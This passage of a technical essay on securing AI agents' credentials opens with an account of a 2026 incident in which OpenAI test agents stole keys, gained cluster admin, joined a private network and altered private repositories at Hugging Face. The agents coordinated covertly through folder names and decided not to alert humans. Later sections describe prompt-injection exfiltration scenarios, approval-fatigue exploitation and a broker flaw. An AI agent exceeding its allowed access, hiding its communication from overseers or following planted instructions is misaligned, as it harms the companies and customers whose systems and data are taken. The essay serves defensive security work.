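Kubernetes lets administrators group several secrets into one object, which is convenient when a program needs them all. But anyone with permission to read the object gets everything in it, which is the opposite of separation of privilege. Splitting the secrets into 136 separate objects would have helped only if the objects also had different permissions, so that control of one machine did not give access to all of them. Otherwise the agents could have read the objects one after another.

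Tailscale (2026), whose private-network software Hugging Face used, writes that security teams once treated a large collection of readable keys as a low-priority problem because most intruders were human and worked at human speed. Agents could split the testing of 136 keys among themselves.

#### The cluster connector

The most powerful credential belonged to a connector, an internal service through which staff and programs reached Hugging Face's clusters. Hugging Face had given the connector one credential for many clusters and placed its account in a group with unlimited rights. According to the company's timeline, an agent used the credential at 22:43 and became an administrator of two clusters within one second. The connector had the same rights on the other clusters set up this way, and the agents reached most of them.

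OpenAI dates this step later, reporting that an agent used a worker's token to read the connector secret shortly before midnight, and around midnight listed about 54 destinations that the connector could reach. OpenAI describes the resulting access as equivalent to an administrator's but limited to reading an inventory. However, early on 12 July agents started new containers in two connected clusters, which goes beyond reading.

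OpenAI calculates that the agents took under 13 hours to go from running code in one worker to having administrative access across several clusters. According to Hugging Face's timeline, they first became cluster administrators after about six and a half hours. Both figures start with the first command and exclude the hours between the disclosure of the worker's secrets and that command.

A separate credential for each cluster, with only the rights the connector needed there, would have confined a thief to one cluster. It would also have helped the investigation, because a record of a shared credential's use does not show where the thief got it.

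#### The private network

Hugging Face protected its internal systems with a virtual private network (VPN), which only approved devices could join. One of the 136 keys could approve new devices. The company used it to add temporary machines for automated software tests, so the key was reusable and did not require a person to confirm each device.

The agents copied this key to sandboxes outside Hugging Face and enrolled 181 devices over several days. Each device received the same access as a test machine. Tailscale found no flaw in its software, because the key worked as designed. A single-use key would have admitted only one device. Tailscale would have preferred that each test machine prove its identity through the cloud provider, with no stored key. The company sells this feature but admits it had not done enough to make customers aware of it.

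#### The source code

An agent found the private key for Hugging Face's code repositories in a set of production secrets at 19:32 on 11 July and set it aside for later. Hugging Face accepted connections to the repositories only from inside its network, so agents used the VPN key to join the network from the Modal sandbox on the evening of 12 July. They downloaded source code at 00:50 on 13 July, about 29 hours after finding the repository key.

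An outsider needed two credentials to get this far, but the cluster stored both among its secrets, which removed the benefit of separation of privilege.

The agents downloaded four private repositories. They changed one of them, proposed the change as a draft, and triggered an automated test that sent a signal over the network. They could not get any change into a release. The draft and its branch were later gone.

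Delinea divides the escalation into twelve steps. By its own labels, four steps read a credential, two create new tokens and four use a credential the agents already had, so Delinea oversimplifies by counting all ten as simple reads of a credential. The other two steps are the uploaded file and the flaw that let agents run code. Still, after the initial flaws, no listed step required guessing a password or defeating a login check. In *A technical timeline of the July 2026 attack on Hugging Face*, skybrian reproduces Hugging Face's own list of weaknesses, which names unsafe dataset processing and three credential-related weaknesses: exposed cloud metadata, overly broad access and long-lived credentials.

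### How separate runs shared what they found

OpenAI intended each agent to work on its own task in isolation, but all of them could reach the same internal server for software packages, which agents also took over during the incident. The agents found that they could create folders on the server, and they used the folder names as messages. Wijk and colleagues estimate that about 1,200 agents sent more than 70,000 messages and files this way between 8 and 13 July, and that about 700 of these agents took part in the attack on Hugging Face.

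Hugging Face's timeline mostly describes a single agent because the activity looked like one campaign from inside the company's systems. The 17,600 recovered actions average about 25 per agent across 700 agents, and no single agent had to find the whole route.

The worker's secrets first leaked at 04:38 on 11 July, and by 05:04 they were on the message board. Hugging Face would have had 26 minutes, early on a Saturday morning, to revoke them before other agents could copy them. After another agent repeated the technique and posted instructions, agents began to abandon their other projects, and the share of active agents taking part in the attack rose from about 20% to over 90%.

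A later run used one of these shared credentials to get cloud storage keys from a worker. It reported on the board that the keys were valid and named the storage they opened. Someone with a stolen key normally has to test it to learn this, but the next agent could read it on the board. Another agent, running on GPT-5.6 Sol, used a credential from the board to read ten protected rows of a dataset without breaking into anything itself.

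Credentials also remained useful after the agents that had found them were gone. At around 01:30 on 12 July, a large group of agents stopped at the same time, including the main coordinators of the attack. Wijk and colleagues suspect that some outside process ended their runs. The remaining agents still had the stolen keys, and about 21 hours later some of them joined the private network and targeted the source code.

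The reports disagree about why the agents did this. Hugging Face and OpenAI say the agents wanted the solutions to their test. Wijk and colleagues found that most wanted to know how an automated scorer would judge their answers, because they wrongly believed it would check their transcripts for cheating. Among 100 agents that joined during the busiest hour, 97 showed an interest in the scorer and 89 in solutions or other agents' work. Another AI model classified the agents, and the researchers didn't have time to check its results closely.

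The same analysis found that 66 of the 100 were interested in getting credentials or infrastructure that the whole group could use. Many agents had only a vague idea of what they might find at Hugging Face. These agents had reason to collect any key that might be useful to somebody, whereas an intruder looking for one file can ignore keys that don't lead to it.

The agents developed rules for using what they had collected. An agent could post a "hold" to ask others to leave a system alone. One agent with access to cloud credentials checked for holds, found none and took this as permission to use the credentials. Nobody with a right to those credentials took part in the decision. In three to six cases in the transcripts, agents considered whether to alert a human to what other agents were doing, but none did. One agent considered reporting exposed credentials but decided that this was not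 its task.

By 13 July the agents were having trouble confirming who had written a message, because anyone could post under any name. One agent accidentally impersonated another and set off an unwanted action. Some agents then began signing important messages with private keys so that others could check who had written them. At least 19 agents published keys and sent a total of 429 signed messages. One agent acted on a signed message without checking the signature.

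The agents kept some material on OpenAI's server and left other tools and stolen files in public places, including datasets on Hugging Face, where later runs could collect them. HiddenLayer's *Field Artifacts from the July 2026 Agent Intrusion* describes two public repositories that the security company noticed during the attack. The company catalogued 547 objects and retrieved 510, including stolen files whose contents were largely intact. Others could have downloaded the same files, so Hugging Face had to consider possible thieves besides OpenAI's agents.

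### What the agents reached

According to the Hugging Face summary that Schneier quotes, the agents accessed only five customer datasets, which appeared to contain challenges and solutions for ExploitGym and the related test CyberGym. They also saw operational records of searches on the dataset server. Hugging Face found no effect on other customers' models, datasets, applications or packages. The agents read from the internal database whose password they had taken, but the logs show no changes or bulk copying.

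Besides the source code, the agents obtained Hugging Face's own database credentials, several kinds of token for its messaging system and dozens of keys for outside services. They also took an issuing key, which let them create valid tokens. OpenAI reports that an agent used one of these forged tokens to download a 731 MB private CyberGym file from a user's account. In Delinea's summary of the Hugging Face timeline, investigators saw forged tokens being used to read only the agents' own private datasets. OpenAI also had the agents' side of the exchange, which may explain why it found more.

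The accounts also differ on the source code. noze reports that Hugging Face's review found no unauthorised changes, while OpenAI says that agents changed a private repository before the draft disappeared. Both agree that nothing the agents wrote reached a released product, and Hugging Face checked that its published packages and container images matched the expected versions.

The damage was limited partly because the agents were looking for test solutions and information about a scorer. The agents sent every cloud command that could have destroyed something in a mode that only checks whether the command would work. But for several hours they had administrator rights on clusters that ran a public service, and an attacker who wanted to steal customers' data or demand a ransom would have started with the same credentials.

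## Keeping secrets out of the environment where code runs

Hugging Face's worker exposed a database password because it held the password while processing strangers' files. The central proposal in recent work on agents and credentials is to keep secrets out of such environments, so that an agent searching them finds no secrets.

The proposal applies to any environment that runs untrusted code, whether a stranger supplied the code or an organisation's own agent wrote it after reading text planted by an attacker. It works only if no copy of the secret remains in that environment. It prevents an attacker from copying the secret, but not from asking the system that holds the secret to use it.

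### Fetching a secret and handing it over

Companies that use a secret store already keep passwords out of code and settings files. A program usually identifies itself to the store, fetches the password and uses it. The store encrypts its contents, records who asked for what, and lets administrators replace a password in one place. But the program still gets a readable copy. *CapSeal* (Jin, Guo and Cheung, 2026) argues that an agent's secrets are most vulnerable when they are being used, because encrypted storage no longer protects them.

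Keeping secrets in the environment suited programs that take the same few steps every time, such as one that produces a nightly report. An agent's steps depend partly on web pages, bug reports and other people's files, so whoever writes these has some influence over what happens to the secret. *Agent Authenticator* (2026), a proposal for giving agents keys held in hardware, describes what agents usually get today as "ambient, exportable, broadly scoped bearer secrets". Everything in the environment can read these secrets, anyone can copy them out, and they give more access than the task requires.

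Services that can perform cryptographic operations for a program without giving it the key, such as HashiCorp's Vault and Amazon's key management service, are older than AI agents. Jin and colleagues point out that such systems trust the program that makes the request. If that program is an agent, someone may have steered it, so the service has to check what each request would do.

*Caging the Agents* (2026) describes this change at a healthcare company. An audit of the company's agents had found credentials in shell start-up files, settings files that every user could read, and .env files in the agents' working folders. The company moved them all into a separate container next to each agent's own. The agent now sends its requests to this second container, which adds the credential and forwards them, so the agent's own container no longer holds any credentials.

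A gateway that only approves or refuses an agent's actions offers weaker protection, because the agent may have another tool that bypasses it. *aiAuthZ* (2026) ranks three remedies. The weakest is to scan the agent's settings for such tools. A better one is to put the agent on a network whose only exit is the gateway. The strongest is to store the secrets only on the gateway, so that an agent that bypasses it reaches the outside service without a credential.

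### Anthropic's Managed Agents

Managed Agents is a service that runs Claude agents on Anthropic's computers. According to Anthropic's *Scaling Managed Agents*, published in April 2026, the company first put all of an agent's components in one container: the session log, the harness (the program that calls the model and carries out its tool requests), the sandbox where Claude's code ran, and the credentials. An attacker could steal the credentials with just a prompt injection that got Claude to read its own environment, then use them to start new, unrestricted sessions and give those sessions work.

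Anthropic moved the harness and the log out of the container and made sure that code in the sandbox could not reach the tokens. It had considered giving each token fewer permissions instead, but reasoned that this relies on an assumption about what Claude cannot do with a limited token, and Claude keeps improving. The company also made the change because a session was lost whenever its container crashed, and engineers could not easily look inside a faulty container, since it often held users' data.

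The new design handles credentials in two ways. The first is for Git, the version-control software. Before the agent starts work, Anthropic uses the customer's token to copy the code repository into the sandbox, and connects the token to the copy's link to the original. The agent can then download and upload changes without handling the token.

That description doesn't specify where the token is kept afterwards, and one common way to connect a token to a Git repository is to write it into a settings file that any program in the sandbox could read. Anthropic's developer guidance, *Managed Agents*, states that the token never enters the container, and that a proxy outside adds it to each Git request after the request has left. Anthropic's *Accessing GitHub* confirms that the same token is used after set-up for later uploads, and customers can replace it while a session is running.

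The other method is for tools that the agent reaches through the Model Context Protocol (MCP), a standard way of connecting models to outside services. Customers put the access tokens for these services in a vault. When Claude calls a tool, the call goes to a proxy along with a token that identifies the session. The proxy uses the session token to find the right credential in the vault, then calls the outside service, so neither the sandbox nor the harness ever has the credential. Anthropic's *The evolution of agentic surfaces* (2026) adds that the vault encrypts what it stores and releases a credential only in response to a signed request.

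At first these two methods did not work for most command-line programs, which read keys from environment variables. An early version of the *Managed Agents* guidance told customers to use an MCP server instead, or to have their own application make the call and return the result. Anthropic later closed much of this gap. *New in Claude Managed Agents* describes an environment variable that contains only a placeholder. The real key replaces the placeholder at the edge of the network, and only in requests to domains the customer has approved.

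For *Inside Claude Managed Agents* (2026), the security company Pluto Security independently created a test agent and searched its sandbox. It found that programs there could reach the internet only through Anthropic's proxy, even after it removed the proxy settings. The cloud metadata service, from which the Hugging Face intruders obtained a machine's credentials, did not respond. Pluto Security considers the vault the platform's strongest security property, though it supports this partly by quoting Anthropic's own description. It also confirmed that the agent can read environment variables, attached files and its standing instructions, so the vault does not protect a real token that a customer puts in any of these.

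### One request through a credential broker

Anthropic's proxies are examples of a credential broker. Suppose an agent has fixed a bug and is about to propose the change on GitHub, a site where programmers share code. The steps below mostly follow Infisical's *Credential Brokering for AI Agents, Explained*. Infisical has a commercial interest in the idea because it makes an open-source broker, but other companies' brokers work similarly.

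1. The agent's environment has a variable for the GitHub token, but its value is a placeholder such as \_\_github_token\_\_. The agent's software puts this in the request exactly as it would a real token.
2. A proxy setting sends the request to the broker instead of GitHub. The software would normally encrypt the request so that only GitHub could read it, which would also prevent the broker from changing it. The broker therefore presents its own certificate for GitHub's address. As Lens' *Credential Bindings* explains, this certificate comes from an authority inside the system, which the agent's software has to trust.
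3. The broker identifies the agent. In OpenClaw's *Shared secret store and egress proxy*, the documentation for a widely used agent program, each command the agent starts gets its own random password for the broker. The broker refuses requests without a valid one.
4. The broker looks up which secret the placeholder stands for and whether that secret may go to this destination. OpenClaw does this before decrypting the secret, and requires the address to match exactly.
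5. The broker decrypts the real token into its own memory and puts it in place of the placeholder.
6. The broker opens a separate encrypted connection to GitHub and sends the finished request. GitHub sees an ordinary request with a valid token.
7. GitHub's reply comes back to the broker, which passes it to the agent.

| Party | What it can see |
|---|---|
| Agent and other code in its environment | The placeholder, the password for the broker, the request as first written, and the reply |
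| Broker | The real token and the full contents of the request and reply |
| Secret store, if separate | The real token and the broker's request for it |
| Someone watching the network beyond the broker | The destination and the amount of traffic, but not the contents |
| GitHub | The real token and the request, with no sign that an agent wrote it |

The broker must check the destination, because otherwise an agent could send the placeholder to an attacker's server and the broker would fill in the real token. Brokers differ in how strict they are. OpenClaw accepts no wildcards and never fills in a secret that has no approved destination. It also does not follow redirects, so a new request to the address a service redirects to must pass the check again. Docker's *Manage credentials* describes sandboxes that allow wildcards for some secrets. Anthropic lets customers mark a credential as unrestricted,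 so it can go anywhere the sandbox's network rules allow.

A service can also return the secret in its reply, for example when an error message repeats the request. OpenClaw states that it does not prevent this. Docker's broker searches replies for some of the secrets it has inserted, including in several common encodings, and masks them, but Docker warns that filtering "cannot guarantee that a secret stays hidden". For instance, a service could split the secret between two fields.

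Security also depends on which parts of a request the broker alters. Infisical replaces the placeholder wherever it appears, which makes it compatible with almost any service. But this could put the secret in a part of the request that the service stores or displays, where the agent might later read it. Docker reduces this risk for custom secrets by replacing placeholders only in designated request headers.

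### Hidden from the model but still in the environment

Some products keep secrets out of the text that the model reads and writes. They might store a reference to a secret in the agent's settings instead of the secret itself, or remove anything that looks like a key from prompts and logs. This is useful because text gets copied to other places. *API Secrets Should Never Become Tokens in the LLM's Vocabulary* (Kenney, Ahmadi and colleagues, 2026) describes how a key that a user pastes into a chat can end up in the conversation history, logs, stored memories, generated code and error messages. Most of those places are designed to store information and make it easy to find.

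An agent with a command line can steal a secret without seeing it, by writing a command that opens a file and sends the contents elsewhere. The model's text then contains the file name and the server address but not the secret, so a filter that looks for keys in that text would find nothing to remove. The Claude Code attack described earlier, in which hidden instructions led the agent to send off keys from a .env file, needed only this kind of access.

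According to OpenClaw, its references to secrets do not isolate one process from another, and an agent can still use file or shell tools to read any plain-text credential left in a folder it can access. An administrator who switches to references must therefore also delete old plain-text copies, which may remain in four kinds of settings file, including .env. OpenClaw also deliberately passes one class of stored values to commands as plain text. The agent can print, send or save these values, so keeping them in the store does not protect them.

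Even if a company keeps its sandbox free of secrets, a user may paste a key into the conversation because the agent says it needs one. Anthropic's guidance warns against this because the key stays in the session's history. OpenClaw lets the agent ask for a secret by name, and the user types it into a masked field that sends it directly to the secret store. This seems sensible because it gives the user an easy alternative to the chat box.

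The environment also includes whatever the sandbox shares with its host machine. Docker's broker can fetch a secret by running a program on the user's computer, outside the sandbox. Docker tells users to keep that program, and any files it loads, out of folders that the sandbox can write to. An agent that could edit the program could in effect run its own code outside the sandbox, with access to the secret.

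Infisical recommends running the agent and the broker on separate machines, because containers on one machine share a kernel (the core of the operating system), and a single kernel flaw can expose the broker's secrets. Claude Mythos Preview's successful attacks on the Linux kernel make this advice more persuasive. A broker in a neighbouring container, as in *Caging the Agents*, still removes the keys from the places an agent would search first, but it is a weaker barrier than a separate machine against an agent that can break out of its container.

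### Tests of two brokers

Jin and colleagues' CapSeal is a broker that runs on the same machine as the agent. The agent asks for permission to do something specific, such as sending one type of request to one address. If the rules allow it, the broker gives the agent a handle that works only within that session, for a limited time and a limited number of uses. The agent then submits its request with the handle, and the broker checks the destination, size and format before adding the secret.

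SSH is a system for logging in to other computers and running commands there. By default, Docker's sandboxes let an agent request SSH signatures from the user's computer while the private key stays outside the sandbox. Jin and colleagues rejected that approach for CapSeal because the agent would still have a general-purpose way to log in, and its misuse is hard to limit. Instead, CapSeal's broker runs the command itself, and only if the command fits an approved pattern and the other computer proves its identity.

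The researchers compared CapSeal with two systems that gave the agent its secrets directly. They used six scripted scenarios, three for web requests and three for SSH. Each set included a legitimate task, an attempt to get the agent to reveal its secret, and an attempt to get the agent to use the secret for something it wasn't permitted to do.

| Scenario | Two systems with direct secrets | CapSeal |
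|---|---|---|
| Web request: secret revealed | 100% | 0% |
| SSH: secret revealed | 0% | 0% |
| Web request: unauthorised use | 0% | 0% |
| SSH: unauthorised use | 0% | 0% |
| Legitimate tasks completed | 100% | 100% |

Only the first row shows a large difference, and it follows almost directly from the design, since a system cannot reveal a key it does not have. The row mainly confirms that the prototype works as intended. In the other scenarios, the attacks failed even against the unprotected systems, so they were too weak to show whether CapSeal helps. The paper gives an upper limit of 3.7% for the rate of unauthorised use, which is what about 100 trials without a single success would imply.

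The trials used fixed prompts and scripts, so no attacker adapted after a failure. Jin and colleagues also exclude an attacker with full control of the machine, who could read the broker's memory or replace its software. This exclusion is significant when the broker shares a machine with the agent.

In September 2026, Kenney and colleagues at Corvic AI tested their company's own product, Corvic Security Vault. Code in Corvic's sandbox specifies which service to contact, and the vault adds the credential outside the sandbox. They ran code inside the sandbox to look for credentials and to see where the vault would send them. They wrote down the expected result of each probe beforehand.

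The sandbox passed all 16 probes that the team counted. None of its 20 environment variables contained anything resembling a credential. Twelve files where programs commonly keep credentials did not exist, and two cloud metadata services did not respond within six seconds. The team also sent requests to three websites that send back whatever they receive, and none of the replies contained a credential. OpenAI's API rejected a request for lack of a credential, even while the sandbox had access to a GitHub connection. A request to GitHub succeeded, which is an important control because a sandbox with no working network would have passed most of the other probes.

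One request, to the economic data service FRED, failed because the vault put the key in a header and FRED expects it in the web address. No secret leaked, and the researchers reasonably scored the failure separately as a fault in function. But a fault like this might tempt a busy developer to paste the key into the code.

Kenney and colleagues do not claim a failure rate from their sixteen hand-picked probes, which cannot establish one. They did not test redirects, attempts to capture tokens during renewal, browser tools, or what happens if an approved service turns hostile. They also did not verify how the vault encrypts its contents or separates customers from one another. They think the most valuable next step is to run an established set of prompt injection attacks against an agent that uses such a vault. Neither their study nor the CapSeal study tested whether a capable agent could get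 into the broker if it spent several days trying.

### Delay, incompatible services and the broker's own credential

Using a broker adds a delay to every request. Jin and colleagues measured this delay over 500 requests for each system and type of connection. The median web request took 0.160 milliseconds without a broker and 0.309 milliseconds with CapSeal, while the median SSH command went from 7.470 to 7.678 milliseconds. But all the tests ran locally, and the SSH figures exclude the time needed to connect. An extra 0.15 milliseconds per request would add 45 milliseconds to 300 consecutive requests, which nobody would notice. If a distant broker added 40 milliseconds per request, the total delay would be 12 seconds. Infisical therefore recommends placing the broker close to the agent.

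Anthropic reports that the median wait for the first piece of a reply on Managed Agents fell by roughly 60%, and that the wait in the slowest cases fell by more than 90%. Replies began sooner because Claude could start thinking before its container was ready, so these figures are little evidence of how much delay a credential proxy adds.

Compatibility is the harder problem. Some programs accept only one particular certificate from a service, so they reject the broker's substitute. OpenClaw can let their traffic through unread, but then it cannot insert a secret. It also cannot replace placeholders inside WebSocket messages, which some services use for continuous two-way communication. Anthropic's placeholders work for most command-line programs that send their key in a web request, but *Authenticate with vaults*, its June 2026 documentation, says that customers who host their own sandboxes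 cannot use them yet. Placeholders also fail for programs that use their key to calculate a signature, because a signature made with a placeholder is invalid. The nightly report from the first example would need a broker that supports its database's login procedure, which may not use web requests.

Each of these exceptions creates pressure to put a real secret back in the sandbox. For example, Docker has a setting that passes real sign-in tokens through to the agent, and Docker warns that using this setting reduces isolation.

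A broker also gathers many secrets in one place. The Hugging Face intrusion showed the danger of this when one stored object yielded 136 keys. Kenney and colleagues cite an earlier case from June 2024, in which Hugging Face found unauthorised access to secrets that customers had stored for applications on its platform, and advised them to replace their keys. Even if the broker is secure, an attacker may be able to use its secrets through another credential. In Managed Agents, anyone with a key to a customer's workspace can attach any of that workspace's vaults to a new session and start an agent that uses the secrets, though they cannot read the secrets themselves.

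Whoever runs the broker can also read the traffic. Pluto Security notes that Anthropic's proxy decrypts everything that leaves the sandbox, including any token a customer has written directly into a request. This will give some organisations a reason to run their own broker.

Finally, the agent must identify itself to the broker, usually with another credential inside the sandbox. Pluto Security found Anthropic's version in the environment variables, where any program could read it. The token was valid for four hours and contained the customer's organisation and a list of all the addresses the sandbox could reach. Pluto Security had approved one address, but the token listed seven because Anthropic had added six of its own. An attacker could use this list to decide where to send stolen data.

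Losing this credential is still much less dangerous than losing a GitHub token. When Pluto Security tried it from a different container, the proxy rejected it. OpenClaw cancels each password when its command ends, and Infisical advises making the broker reachable only from the agent's private network, so that a copied password is useless elsewhere. An attacker who controls the agent can still send requests through the broker while the agent is running.

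CapSeal doesn't use a password for this step because the operating system identifies the connecting process to the broker. This works only if the agent and the broker are on the same machine, which Infisical advises against.

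## Misuse of a credential the agent never sees

A broker keeps an attacker from copying a key, but an agent under the attacker's control can still ask the broker to use it. *Credentials should never reach the model*, a blog post by the AI software vendor DataRobot, argues that a broker reduces credential theft to an "attempted misuse" that other rules may still catch. This helps because a stolen key works until someone cancels it, while misuse ends when the agent loses access to the broker. The agent can still do a lot of damage before then.

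*Delegation Without Trust* (2026) lists this threat separately from token theft and describes it this way: "The agent is authorized; the use is not intended." Authentication and authorization both succeed, so neither stops the agent.

### The confused deputy

The problem is older than AI agents. *The Confused Deputy* (Hardy, 1988) describes an incident at Tymshare, a company that sold time on shared computers. Users could run a compiler and name a file to receive its debugging output. The compiler also kept statistics in a system folder, so the engineers had given it permission to write anywhere in that folder, which also held the company's billing records. A user named the billing file as the place for the debugging output, and the compiler overwrote the records.

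Users were supposed to be able to name an output file, and the compiler to write in the folder. Hardy traced the fault to the combination. The compiler had authority from both the user and the folder permission, but could not specify which one it was using for a given file.

Adding rules did not solve this. Banning writes to the billing file would have left other sensitive files exposed, and banning writes to the whole folder would have blocked people with a legitimate reason to write there. The conditions for opening a file eventually contained fourteen "ands" and "ors". The engineers then let programs choose between their two authorities, but some programs soon needed more than two.

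Hardy's preferred remedy was the capability, a single object that both identifies a file and grants the right to use it. A user would give the compiler a capability for the notes file, but could not give it one for the billing records without having the right to change them.

*A Framework for Formalizing LLM Agent Security* (2026) defines the problem for agents. Let R be the set of permitted pairs of a party and a resource. An agent acts as a confused deputy when it uses a resource for a user and

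(user, resource) ∉ R, but (agent, resource) ∈ R

An employee who isn't allowed to open the salary database might ask an agent that can open it. A service can prevent this by allowing only what both the employee and the agent are permitted to do. Malicious instructions planted in text the agent reads are harder to deal with, because the agent's user may have every right to the data.

### A mailbox and a customer database

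Suppose a company's agent reads the support mailbox, looks up customers in a database and replies to their emails. A broker holds the mailbox token and the database password. A message arrives that looks like a complaint but also contains instructions to collect customer records and email them to the sender. If the model follows the instructions, the requests go as follows.

1. The agent requests the message. The mail service is an approved destination, so the broker adds the token.
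2. The agent requests the records of 5,000 customers. The database is also an approved destination, so the broker supplies the password. The agent's account may read the customer table, and the database returns the records.
3. The agent sends a reply containing the records. This request goes to the same mail service as the first one, and the broker adds the token again.

Neither secret has left the broker, and the logs show a known account doing things it is allowed to do. If the company replaced both credentials the next day, the same email would work again.

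Checking the user's rights as well as the agent's would not have helped. The support employee who runs the agent may read every customer's record, so the definition above does not cover this case. The person who wrote the email does not have that right, but no system treated that person as someone making a request. *Authorization Architectures for Tool-Using AI Agents* (2026) therefore recommends asking what authority untrusted content can cause an agent to use. In this example, anyone who writes to the support address might be able to read the whole customer table.

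Identra's *What is the confused deputy problem?* cites a similar case that the security company Invariant Labs reported in May 2025. Planted text in a GitHub issue led an agent to put data from private repositories into a public pull request. The data never had to leave GitHub, so limiting the agent to GitHub would not have prevented the leak.

### Limits on what the broker will do

The most effective change in the mailbox example would be to replace free-form database queries with a fixed request type, such as "get the record of the customer who sent this message". The broker would take the sender's address from the mail service rather than from the agent. This works like Hardy's capability, since the message both identifies the record and grants the right to read it. An agent that can only make this request cannot ask for 5,000 records, even if the email contains instructions to do so.

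Somebody has to define each request type in advance, and the broker will refuse sensible requests that nobody foresaw. For instance, a customer who writes from a new address will need help from a person.

Some brokers restrict which requests can use a credential. *A sandbox without a network boundary is only half a sandbox* (Tuttle, 2026) describes how Vercel Sandbox, a service for running untrusted code, can add a credential only to requests with a particular destination, path and method. An agent might then be able to submit results to a service but not read from it. But all three can be the same whether a request sends one customer's record or 5,000. Vercel therefore also lets customers route requests through their own proxy, which can inspect the contents.

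Limits on destinations have to cover the final recipient as well as the service that delivers the message. A rule that the agent may reply only to people who have written in does not by itself exclude the attacker in this example, who has written in. The rule becomes useful when combined with the fixed lookup, because the attacker can then get only their own record.

Volume limits slow down misuse that the other rules miss. If the broker releases at most 20 records an hour, collecting 5,000 takes 250 hours, or more than ten days. If 50 agents each have their own limit, it takes five hours, so the broker should also limit the total across all agents. An attacker cannot shorten this delay by being faster or more patient, as it could with an attack route that is only tedious. But the limit does not protect a customer if the attacker wants only that customer's record.

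Spending limits work the same way. They cap the total loss but allow any single payment that fits under the cap.

Separating read access from write access helps only if the company considers what each allows. A read-only database password would have stopped the agent from altering records, but this attack stole the records by reading them. The dangerous write access was to the mailbox. *Containing the Autonomous Operator* (Podala Narasimha, 2026) uses a rule that Willison popularised and Meta formalised. Under this rule, serious harm typically requires one agent session to combine untrusted input, access to sensitive data or powerful actions, and a way to send information out or change something.

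The support agent can read emails, query the database and send messages. The company could divide this work between two agents, one that only reads emails and another that queries the database and sends messages but receives only a structured summary from the first. An attacker who plants text in an email could still get a false order number into the summary, but would find it much harder to give the second agent new instructions.

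A more ambitious approach labels data by its source and controls where data with each label may go. *Agent Security is a Systems Problem* explains that this is difficult with language models because a model mixes everything it reads, so for now the system has to assume that every input influenced the output. After one lookup in a customer database, even a harmless reply would count as customer data, and someone would have to authorise an exception before the agent could send it.

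All these limits fail if the agent can bypass the broker. DataRobot warns that an agent can do so if it has general internet access and a credential it has found elsewhere.

### A policy with three outcomes

In October 2026, Podala Narasimha, an independent researcher, published a reference architecture for agents that operate Kubernetes clusters. The design assumes that an attacker fully controls the agent. The agent cannot contact the cluster directly, so it sends each request to a gateway, which checks both the tool and the details of the request against a written policy. Separate tool servers hold the credentials and carry out the requests that the gateway permits.

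The same tool can be harmless or disastrous depending on the details of the request. For example, changing the number of running copies of a program from four to five is routine, but changing it to zero shuts the program down. A sample policy sorts requests as follows.

| Decision | Requests |
|---|---|
| Allowed | Reading settings, logs and measurements in the agent's assigned areas; proposing a change to an approved code repository |
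| Allowed with approval | Restarting a program, changing its number of copies, or closing a machine to new work, in the agent's assigned production areas |
| Refused | Reducing a program to zero copies; acting outside the assigned areas; anything else the policy does not permit |

When a request needs approval, the gateway holds it and shows a human reviewer the requester's identity, the stated reason, the exact details and a preview of the result. The approval expires and applies only to that exact request, so the agent cannot use it for a different action.

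The cluster independently applies some of the gateway's rules. If a log entry contains planted text telling the agent to shut down a shop's checkout, the gateway should refuse the resulting request, and the cluster should still refuse it if the gateway is misconfigured. Podala Narasimha analyzed this attack in theory and did not measure how often the design stops real attacks.

Even this short policy does not quite match the rest of the design. An accompanying table lets agents restart programs freely in development environments, where mistakes do little harm, but the sample policy has no rule permitting this, so it would refuse the restart. The mismatch is harmless because the policy refuses requests by default. If it allowed them by default, a missing rule would let a dangerous request through.

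A similar policy for the mailbox might let the agent look up the sender's record and reply to the sender, require approval for emails to anyone else, and refuse bulk exports.

### Approval when the agent never tires

A policy can block actions that somebody has identified as harmful, but it cannot determine whether a permitted action is wise. Podala Narasimha leaves that judgement to people and acknowledges the risk of approval fatigue, in which people who see too many requests stop reading them carefully.

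Even without an attacker, if an agent submits 300 requests a day and each takes 20 seconds to review, someone spends 100 minutes a day approving mostly harmless actions. An agent under an attacker's control can also keep rewording a harmful request. If the reviewer wrongly approves one harmful request in 100, and the mistakes are independent, an agent that submits 100 versions has a 63% chance of getting at least one approved. Tying each approval to one exact request does not prevent this, because every version is a new request.

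A limit on refusals helps much more. Podala Narasimha's design includes a circuit breaker, which stops the agent after repeated refusals and hands the matter to a person. Stopping the agent after three refusals reduces the chance of a wrong approval to about 3%. That figure assumes mistakes are independent, which is unlikely in practice. A reviewer who understood the first request will probably recognise the second version, while one who approves out of habit may accept the first.

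Reviewers should decide from the exact details of the request and the preview. They should give little weight to the stated reason, since the agent wrote it and may have been following planted text. An agent can probably produce a persuasive reason easily, given that in AISI's exercise one invented several people to pressure a software maintainer.

People also need to approve requests somewhere the agent cannot reach. *The Agent Clicks Approve* (2026) describes how planted text on a web page makes browser agents authorise access that was not part of their task. If the approval button is in the same browser, the agent may press it.

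*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* advises against relying on a second AI model to spare people the fatigue of reviewing requests, because nobody can specify exactly what such a model will allow, and attackers can write text designed to mislead it too. It seems better to use fixed rules for most requests and send people only those that are rare and hard to undo.

*SUDP* (2026) proposes a protocol for using secrets. An agent can only request an operation, which needs explicit authorisation, and it receives only the result. This gives strong protection if people authorise a few important operations, but for a busy support mailbox it would cause approval fatigue.

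### The broker as a target

A broker holds many secrets, accepts input from code that may be hostile, and must be reachable whenever an agent is working. In *Never Give an AI Agent a Credential*, Bhinder (2026) describes adding a feature to an open-source broker and warns that a bug in such software "leaks the key, injects the wrong secret, or fails open", meaning that it lets requests through when a check does not work. Bhinder wrote the feature with an AI agent and had other agents review it. Among other faults, the reviewing agents found that the broker never tested one of its own tokens at start-up, so a bad token would have failed silently later.

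*Agent Security is a Systems Problem* recommends that the components that enforce security be small and built only for that purpose. OpenAI's package server, which the agents took over before the Hugging Face intrusion, was a general-purpose service that could make internet requests for them.

#### An approval that Docker's broker did not check

In November 2026, Endor Labs' *CVE-2026-136998* disclosed a flaw in Docker's sandbox broker. When developers approved a third-party agent configuration, the broker recorded which destinations could receive their key. According to The Hacker News' *Docker Sandboxes Flaw Lets Malicious AI Agent Kit Updates Steal Developers' API Keys* (2026), the broker later checked only that an approval existed, not which destinations it covered. A malicious update to the configuration could therefore make the broker send the real key to an attacker without asking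 the developer again.

The log did not show that the broker had added a key to the connection. By default, all sandboxes on a machine shared the same stored secrets, so the theft would have affected them all. Docker fixed the flaw on 30 November, eleven weeks after releasing the version that introduced it, and there were no reports of attacks. Saltzer and Schroeder had warned in 1975 about relying on remembered permission checks. Podala Narasimha's gateway guards against a similar trick by storing a fingerprint of each approved tool's description and blocking the tool if the description changes.

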